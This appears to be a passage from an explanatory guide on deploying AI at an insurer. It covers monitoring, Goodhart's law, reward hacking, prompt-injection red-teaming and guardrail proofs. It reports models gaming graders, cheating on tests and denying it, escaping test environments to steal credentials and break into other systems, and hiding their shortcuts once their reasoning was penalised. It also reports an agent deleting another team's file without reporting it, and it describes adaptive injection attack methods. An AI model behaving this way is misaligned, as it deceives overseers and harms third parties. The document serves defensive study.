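After release, the insurer relies on drift alarms. If the classifier normally gives 4% of claims a high score, the insurer should expect about 40 high scores in a week with 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of about 6. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off above 58 or below 22. Staff also need to limit the number of alarms. If they monitor 50 measures every week and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, they will investigate a false alarm every two weeks on average.

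These alarms detect changes in the claims or scores, but not a change in how likely a given kind of claim is to be fraudulent. If fraudsters start filing claims that look exactly like honest ones, only investigation will reveal it. The insurer's monthly check of 200 randomly chosen paid claims would find two frauds on average if 1% were fraudulent, and four if the rate doubled. But it would find four or more about 14% of the time even if the rate stayed at 1%, so staff would need several months of results to be confident that it had risen.

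The labels can drift as well. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether a doctor ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order these, so the model could seem more accurate because doctors responded to it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, so the alerts are unlikely to have had a large effect on the labels.

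Before responding to an alarm by training the existing model further on recent data, the insurer should compare this with training a new model. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared further training with several alternatives, using records of 216,536 intensive care stays. Further training consistently did worse, although earlier researchers had usually chosen it.

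The system needs a safe fallback. If the classifier abstains, crashes or triggers an alarm, the payment program should refer the claim to a person and never pay by default. The insurer also has to plan for the extra work, because a hailstorm that produces claims the classifier can't handle will send hundreds of them to the same few people in one week.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

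Referring a prediction to a person relies on that person noticing when the model is wrong, and experiments suggest that people often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at each experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

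*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately 457 clinicians diagnosed cases with and without a model's predictions. They diagnosed 73% of cases correctly on their own. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians images that explained the biased predictions did not help significantly.

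Both experiments used test cases. Doctors may take more care with real patients, but in real work they also face many more false alarms. With the sepsis model, hospital staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeated alerts reduces the number of alerts without making each one more accurate. The model could still be useful, because it often flagged patients hours before doctors ordered tests or treatment. However, the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

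The insurer can make its reviews more reliable by asking investigators to record a verdict before they see the model's score. It can also mix in old claims with known answers and measure how many errors the investigators catch. Neither step helps with a claim that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because that claim never reaches an investigator unless the insurer picks it at random.

### Why reliability on average does not stop an attacker

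Several of these practices also protect against attacks. Range checks reject some malicious inputs, an alarm may detect a fraud ring as well as a hailstorm, and a payment program that refers doubtful claims to staff does so whether or not an attack caused the doubt.

Average accuracy weights each input by how often it occurs. A photograph that a fraudster has altered to deceive the model almost never occurs among honest claims, so its weight is close to zero. A model can therefore be right on 99.9% of ordinary photographs and wrong on every altered one. Good results on grainy photographs don't show that the model can withstand these alterations, since random noise does far less damage than changes an attacker has chosen.

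Abstention has the same weakness. The fraudster can look for a change that makes the model confidently wrong, so that the claim keeps only the label "honest" and nobody reviews it. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply, because a claim designed to beat the classifier is not exchangeable with 500 ordinary ones. An alarm that counts high scores won't go off, because the fraudster's claims get low scores. The random investigations are harder to evade, because a fraudster has no influence over which paid claims the insurer selects.

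## When a system meets its measured objective but not the intended one

If the insurer had its assistant trained further, with a reward for closing cases quickly and getting high ratings from claimants, the assistant could earn that reward by paying whatever each claimant asked for. The insurer would lose money while the score improved, even with no attacker and with claims similar to last year's. The score is a proxy objective, and raising it no longer produces the intended outcome.

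Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of scientists, whom institutions often judge by citation counts because nobody can directly measure how good a scientist is.

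### Why the winner's score is too high

A proxy can mislead even if nothing exploits it. Suppose the insurer writes 100 versions of the assistant's system prompt, tests each on a sample of old cases and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each score M is the version's true value G plus an error ξ, where G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Its expected true value is

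E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

which is half its score, or about 1.8. If the error variance is three times larger, the winner scores about 5.0 but is worth only about 1.25. A noisier test therefore produces a more impressive winner and a worse prompt.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart and describes it as the easiest form to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the score. A wider search still helps. The best of 10,000 versions would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7.

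### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one version in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds 20 points, whatever the version's true value. Among 100 versions, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the fault, and the winner is worth about 1.6 on average. Among 10,000 versions, about ten trigger it and one of them wins. The insurer has in effect chosen from only ten versions, so the winner is worth about 1.1, less than when the insurer searched a hundredth as many.

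El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of the proxy becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The strong form can occur when the proxy's errors have a heavier tail than the true values. Their analysis suggests that if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The risk is much lower when the errors are normally distributed.

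Whether the error depends on the true value also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes an example in which the true value is lowest when the proxy is highest. The assistant that pays everyone is similar, because its ratings overstate its value most when it gives away the most money.

Developers of language models often try to limit the effect of errors in the reward by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. If some answer scores a million by mistake, a model that gives it once in 10,000 conversations raises its average score by 100. The model behaves as before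 in the other 9,999, so the penalty is tiny and the true value barely changes. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising harder can keep increasing the true value.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open models that developers use to score answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But one model was small and the other medium-sized, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of the true value.

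### Clicks and fraud labels

Ordinary predictive systems have this problem too. Internet platforms train recommendation systems to predict and increase clicks or watch time, which probably seemed like reasonable signs that users valued what they saw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite arguments that maximising these measures has promoted misinformation, polarisation and anger. In their simplified simulation, recommendations gradually change a user's preferences, and the strong form of Goodhart's law appears. A test on old clicks can't detect this change in preferences, because the data don't show how users would react to the new recommendations.

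The insurer's fraud classifier also learns a proxy, since its labels record what investigators concluded and not what claimants did. If investigators have always looked hardest at old cars, they will have found more fraud there, and undetected fraud on new cars will be labeled "honest". The classifier then sends them more claims for old cars, which produces more labels of the same kind. Test results on held-out claims would look excellent because those claims have the same bias, but the random investigations would gradually expose the bias.

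### How language models exploit their scores

Reward hacking is scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It is a particular risk in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program or another model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to three things acting together: a simple reward stands in for complicated human aims, training amplifies the gaps between the reward and those aims, and the model and its grader adapt to each other.

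A model can pass SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether models can repair software, without repairing any. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the tests run in the same environment as the model's submitted code, so a model can submit a nine-line file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. They built this exploit themselves, but models have found others. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the project's history.

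Recent models vary widely in how often they do this. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

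A model with a low exploit rate on one test may still have a high rate on another. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 earlier models. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An insurer choosing a model can use such results to exclude the worst candidates, but it still needs tests based on its own tasks.

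### What reward hacking teaches a model

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including by sabotaging code for safety research. The researchers had given the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The worse behavior in unrelated tests largely disappeared when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, even though it continued to cheat. Because the researchers supplied the methods and chose the vulnerable tasks, the experiment didn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

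In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with a larger experiment on 80 training environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated cyber tasks, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. A version of the model from before this training never did. The trained model behaved well in tests with no clear grader, which makes such problems hard to find. A real case occurred in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA.

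Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it predicts a grader will reward. They used harmless choices of programming style, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward the first style, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the second.
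2. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style. A large difference in the grader's favour meant that the model followed the grader over the other authority.

The difference tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, while the models' preferences among other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, a model promised its supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept this promise much more in the late version than in an early one. The team checked the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack. The average difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

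The versions of o3 predate its safety training, and o3 is well behind current models, so these results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves. But they suggest that a good score on a safety test may mean only that the model has learned what graders of such tests reward. Anthropic acknowledges in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe its model's misalignment was.

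### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In October 2026 Google described what happened when it accidentally penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

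If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentions would have seen a modest improvement even though the problem got worse.

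The run was not part of any production model, and Google had not designed it as an experiment but analysed it afterwards. In a comparable run with the written reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions in the first run. One pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But OpenAI researchers had seen the same pattern in earlier experiments, where heavy training against a monitor that read the model's reasoning produced hacking that the monitor could no longer detect.

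### Measures that are harder to game

The insurer can start by judging the assistant on several measures with different weaknesses, such as staff recalculations of a sample of payments, the number of reopened cases, complaints, and the time taken. In the example with 100 prompts, averaging four measures with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter, and the winning prompt's true value would be about 2.2 instead of 1.8. If all four measures came from the same customer survey, they would share most of their errors, and the average would be little better than a single measure.

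At least one measure should play no part in training or selection. On an independent test, the winning prompt would score 1.8 on average, which is its true value, rather than the 3.5 that got it selected. If the insurer then tries another 100 prompts to find one that does well on the independent test, that test has also become a target, and the insurer needs a new test.

Held-out tests are less useful for proving that a model cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected answers into the code or edit the tests. Held-out tests improved detection only slightly. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, though ambiguous cases still need a person. The likely reason for the difference is that a program may fail a held-out test because of an ordinary mistake, whereas a judge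 that reads the code can detect a list of copied answers.

### Attacking the grader first

Developers should test the grader as though someone were trying to cheat it, preferably before they train anything against it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a programming agent to do this:

1. The agent studies how the benchmark calculates its scores and marks each place where the grader relies on something the tested model can change.
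2. It looks for eight common kinds of flaw, such as answers stored where the model can read them, or a judge that obeys instructions hidden in the model's output.
3. It writes an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving the tasks, using only information and actions that would be available to a model in a normal test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. An extended version then repaired the flaws and attacked again. This reduced the share of exploitable tasks from almost 100% to below 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. After at most three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in two of the four, WebArena and OSWorld, though a stronger model might find more flaws.

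A less technical version would suit the insurer. Before it rewards the assistant for closed cases, it could ask a few claims handlers how they would close as many as possible without helping anyone. They might suggest marking a case as closed whenever a claimant takes more than an hour to reply. The insurer could then count only cases that stay closed for 30 days.

Tasks with no legitimate solution also show whether a system will try to get around the rules. Anthropic has added a hacking exercise to its tests that a model can't complete without going outside the permitted targets. Similarly, the insurer could give the assistant a test claim that no rule allows it to pay, and check whether it says so or tries to split the claim into two smaller ones.

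### Reviewing the top scores and releasing in stages

Staff should look closely at the highest-scoring outputs, because large scoring errors are concentrated there. If ten of 10,000 prompts trigger the fault that adds 20 points, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, but almost all of the ten highest scores will come from those prompts. The insurer might likewise read the conversations from the assistant's fastest and best-rated days. It should keep taking random samples too, since they show how the assistant usually performs.

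Limiting what a system can change reduces the harm when a shortcut goes undetected. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An agent that could delete only its own team's files could not have deleted it. The insurer's assistant needs permission to add notes to a claim, but not to delete a complaint or change the estimate staff use to check its payments.

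Any new version should start with a small share of the work. If the insurer normally makes 40 automatic payments a day, it could give the new version four of them, chosen at random, and have staff recalculate all four. After 30 days it would have 120 results. If 5% of the payments were wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be only 0.2%. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be 30%, so a month's trial can reveal a serious problem but may miss a small one. Some effects, such as claimants learning that the assistant agrees to everything, may appear only after wider release, so the insurer should be able to return to the old version quickly.

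### Whether this is a security problem

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be "secure by design", and they describe most of the flaws in computer security terms, as failures of isolation, excessive permissions and misplaced trust. The comparison is a good one because training tries many behaviours and reinforces whatever scores well. A rare flaw in the grader can therefore determine what the model does, just as a rare flaw in a website can let an attacker in. The nine-line file would work equally well for a model in training and for a company that wanted to advertise a false score, and the same repair would stop both.

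The July incident is another reason to treat safety and security together. The OpenAI agents were trying to complete a test, but Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in, and its defences had to work whatever the agents were trying to do. Separate teams might also miss such cases, because a safety team might treat the agents' behaviour as a training problem while a security team watches for outsiders and overlooks the company's own agents.

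The comparison fails when the flaw is in the specification. Security engineers usually know what they are protecting and whom to keep out. But if the insurer rewards speed, there is no outsider to exclude, and a program that measures speed accurately will still reward the wrong thing, even if it is perfectly protected. *Embedded Agency* follows earlier work in describing four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, only one of which involves an adversary. The example with 100 prompts involves the regressional kind, which needs a statistical discount, and treating it as an attack would waste effort.

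A developer can also change a model's reward, inspect its weights or discard it, options an insurer doesn't have with a fraudster. But penalising a model's written reasoning may destroy the best available evidence of its misbehaviour. A fraudster who has been fined may likewise stop talking about fraud while still committing it, but investigators can look for other evidence, such as bank records.

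For these reasons, the insurer should probably divide the work by task rather than by the labels "safety" and "security". Its security staff are well placed to attack the grader and restrict the assistant's permissions, whether the danger comes from a fraudster or from training. Deciding whether a fast, highly rated settlement was the right one takes a claims handler who knows what the policy covers and what the repair should have cost.

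## Testing defences before release and repairing them afterwards

Before release, the insurer's security staff should attack the assistant themselves. Suppose they put 500 published examples of hidden instructions into test invoices, one in each, and none obtains a payment. They have learned that the assistant resists those 500 instructions. But a fraudster whose first attempt fails can change the wording and try again, and a fixed set of examples doesn't test for that.

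### Why published attacks make a defence look strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's restrictions. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to beat it.

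In each attack, the attacker repeatedly wrote some messages, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the scored results to write the next batch. One type of attack used the model's gradients to improve the messages, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third searched for better wordings among changes that a language model suggested. The fourth relied on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

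Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of these attacks, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Competitors found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

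The attackers had plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An ordinary fraudster with less computing power would do worse. The tests also differed between defences, so the results can't tell us which of the 12 is best. But they do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence of security, as researchers had already found with image classifiers.

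### Attacking current models with a team of agents

By autumn 2026, newer models seemed to have closed much of the gap. Human-written attacks from a public competition run by Gray Swan succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

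The researchers, from Google DeepMind, built 100 scenarios. In one, a user asks a model to book a tutoring session, and the model also has tools for keeping health records. The attacker can add text to the result of the last booking step, and succeeds if the model then records a particular set of vital signs with every detail correct. The researchers chose harmless goals like this to test whether the model follows an outsider's instructions at all, since a model may refuse a harmful action simply because it is harmful.

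The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 messages per scenario, for a maximum of 320 attempts. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far, and each team began with a strategy that had worked against an older Gemini model. The table shows how often each model withstood the attack when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested, controlled the agents.

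| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When weaker Gemini models controlled the agents, they broke no Gemini 4 Argon scenarios in 150 attempts, whereas Argon broke 13. A score of nearly 100% on an older benchmark may therefore mean only that the benchmark's attacks are out of date, and a test with last year's attacker will probably overstate a model's security against this year's.

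Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a complete product should resist attacks better. In a smaller test with those defences on, the agents broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 attempts each. The attacks were probably also easier because their goals were harmless. The insurer's assistant has the same weakness, because paying a garage 420 euros is a normal action for it and doesn't look harmful either.

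### Injection rates for current models

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from the Opus 5 card, that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with a browser agent and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a more general test by Gray Swan.

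Results for earlier Claude models show how much such figures depend on the test. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic reported that model's browser results.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | Success in any of 129 scenarios | 0% |
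| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | Success in 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent that uses a screen, no safeguards | Success on the first attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
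| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | Success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent, adaptive attacks | Share of all individual attacks | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with safeguards | Share of all individual attacks | 1.4% |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 ranges from 1.4% to 63%, depending on the test. Some tests count individual attacks, and others count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. The attacks may be old or written for the model being tested, and the model may be using a browser, a programming tool or a whole screen. An insurer therefore learns almost nothing by comparing one supplier's 2% with another's 4% from a different test. GPT-5.6's rate of just under 4%, for example, came from attacks by GPT-Red, which had practised on OpenAI's models. To compare two models, the insurer has to test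 both in its own system, using the same attack methods and number of attempts.

These figures also cover only instructions from third parties. In agent tests run without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. The insurer's users are claimants, some of whom are dishonest, so the insurer needs to test what they can achieve by asking directly.

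### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose the insurer's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. They can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, because the upper limit after n attempts with no successes is about 3/n. If two attempts had succeeded, the best estimate would be 0.7%, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.1%.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A system can therefore withstand every attack in a test and still be broken more often than not by a fraudster who makes 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is at most 5%, the insurer would need to show a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, which would take about 5,800 test attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

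The same calculation applies to published results. If the 129 browser scenarios are a random sample of similar scenarios, finding no successes rules out a success rate above about 2.3%, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The Opus 4.5 results don't fit this assumption. At 4.7% per attempt, independent attempts would succeed 38% of the time within 10 tries and 99% within 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%.

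A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of them are impossible to break and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because attempts on the unbreakable half always fail. Repeated attacks are then less dangerous overall than the simple formula suggests, although the weak half is more vulnerable than the average implies.

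Attackers can also learn from earlier attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the first 150 attempts broke 13 of the 100 scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon. At the same rate, the other 170 would have broken about 15 more. They broke 21, though some of the difference may be luck.

Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the attacking agents had no recorded strategies to use. When the agents recorded each new success and used it in later scenarios, the model resisted only 5%. Fraudsters who share successful wordings would benefit in the same way.

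Testers can overestimate how much they have tested. If they write 30 attacks and make ten small variations of each, the variations of an attack may succeed or fail together. The 300 attempts then provide little more information than 30 would. If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is therefore nearer 10% than 1%.

None of these limits applies to a better attacker. The weaker Gemini models broke none of Argon's 100 scenarios, which would suggest a limit of about 3%, but the stronger attacker then broke 13%. An insurer should therefore report a test result with who attacked, what they knew and how many attempts they had.

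### How the insurer might run its tests

Red-teaming should start from the losses in the threat model. The testers should try to get a payment on a claim that doesn't qualify, by any means. The insurer should give them the system prompt and the payment rules. If a tester persuades the assistant to request a payment but the payment program rejects it, the insurer should record both that the assistant failed and that the system prevented the loss. The assistant's failures show how much the insurer relies on the payment program.

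NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that both people and AI systems test an agent's controls before release. It limits AI attackers to settings where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. The insurer could rent a strong model to attack a copy of its system that holds invented claims and has no connection to a bank. It should also spend some of the budget on human testers, particularly fraud investigators, who may think of a false claim that needs no hidden instruction.

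Each round should also include honest messages that resemble attacks, so that the testers can count wrongful refusals.

### A proof about guardrails

Testing can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST and the lead author of its catalogue of attacks, argues that some always will remain. He adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

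Vassilev starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Everything the system does is computation, and its owner has a policy that forbids some prompts. The guardrails are a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a hostile prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
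2. Choose a large number n. For a forbidden prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many x.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
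4. This program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n would have output x, and T would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof of T for any x, even though T is often true.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. Neither proof gives an attacker a method for finding such a prompt.

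The conclusion may not follow from the theorem. The checker can't verify how short a program could produce the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing this. A filter that blocks everything stops every hostile prompt, although it is useless. The conclusion seems to need the further assumption that the filter must let useful prompts through and distinguish them from hostile ones by their meaning.

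Extending the argument to real systems raises a similar difficulty. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Nobody could write it, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. This is a strong practical reason to expect gaps, but it is different from Gödel's.

### Which rules software can enforce exactly

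Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that inspects a model's outputs. They call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether a given output is forbidden.

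A guard can enforce a policy exactly if and only if an algorithm can decide whether any given output is permitted, because that decision is all an exact guard has to make. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Software can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases because checking text against the list is decidable, but whether a program will ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates this with a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one by one and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists, is true. A guard that could correctly classify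 every program from its code would therefore have to settle an open problem in mathematics.

Monitoring a program as it runs is much easier, because the monitor only has to block forbidden actions. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. For example, the insurer's payment program can enforce the rule "Never pay an account that has been on file for less than 30 days" by checking how long the account has been on file before each payment.

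The monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in the text. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that a policy covers flood damage, the action is only "send a message", so the monitor has to interpret the message itself.

### What the proofs imply for practice

These results concern the worst case and don't show that guardrails usually fail. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no minimum for a guard's average error. When Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were not typical and came from programs designed to be difficult. An insurer's filter could therefore be almost always right.

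A low average error rate may still be expensive if an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose an insurer filters 50,000 messages a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, 4% of the hostile messages succeed, and each success costs 4,800 euros. Then 50 messages are hostile and two succeed, so the insurer loses 9,600 euros a year even though the filter makes a mistake on only 0.004% of all messages.

The insurer should be suspicious of any supplier that promises a filter no prompt can get past. A more useful promise includes an error rate, the kind of use and attacker it applies to, and who deals with the mistakes. Rules that must never fail belong in the payment program, which can enforce them.

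NIST draws three recommendations from Vassilev's proof: keep looking for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The recommendations would be sensible even without the proof, since the experiments by Nasr and Kurakin and their colleagues also support them. If a fraudster can gain at most 5,000 euros per policy, the insurer may not need an especially strong defence to make an attack unprofitable.

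### Logs and reports from outside

The insurer will learn about some failures after release only if it has kept good records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the stored records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that in three cases a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Anthropic would probably never have found these incidents if it had deleted the records.

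For each conversation, the insurer should store the message and attachments, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool request, and the payment program's decision. The assistant must not be able to edit these logs. They will contain medical details, so few people should have access, and the insurer needs to set a date for deleting them. But if it deletes logs after 30 days and a fraudster's hidden instruction has worked for 60, it can't trace the payments from the first 30 days.

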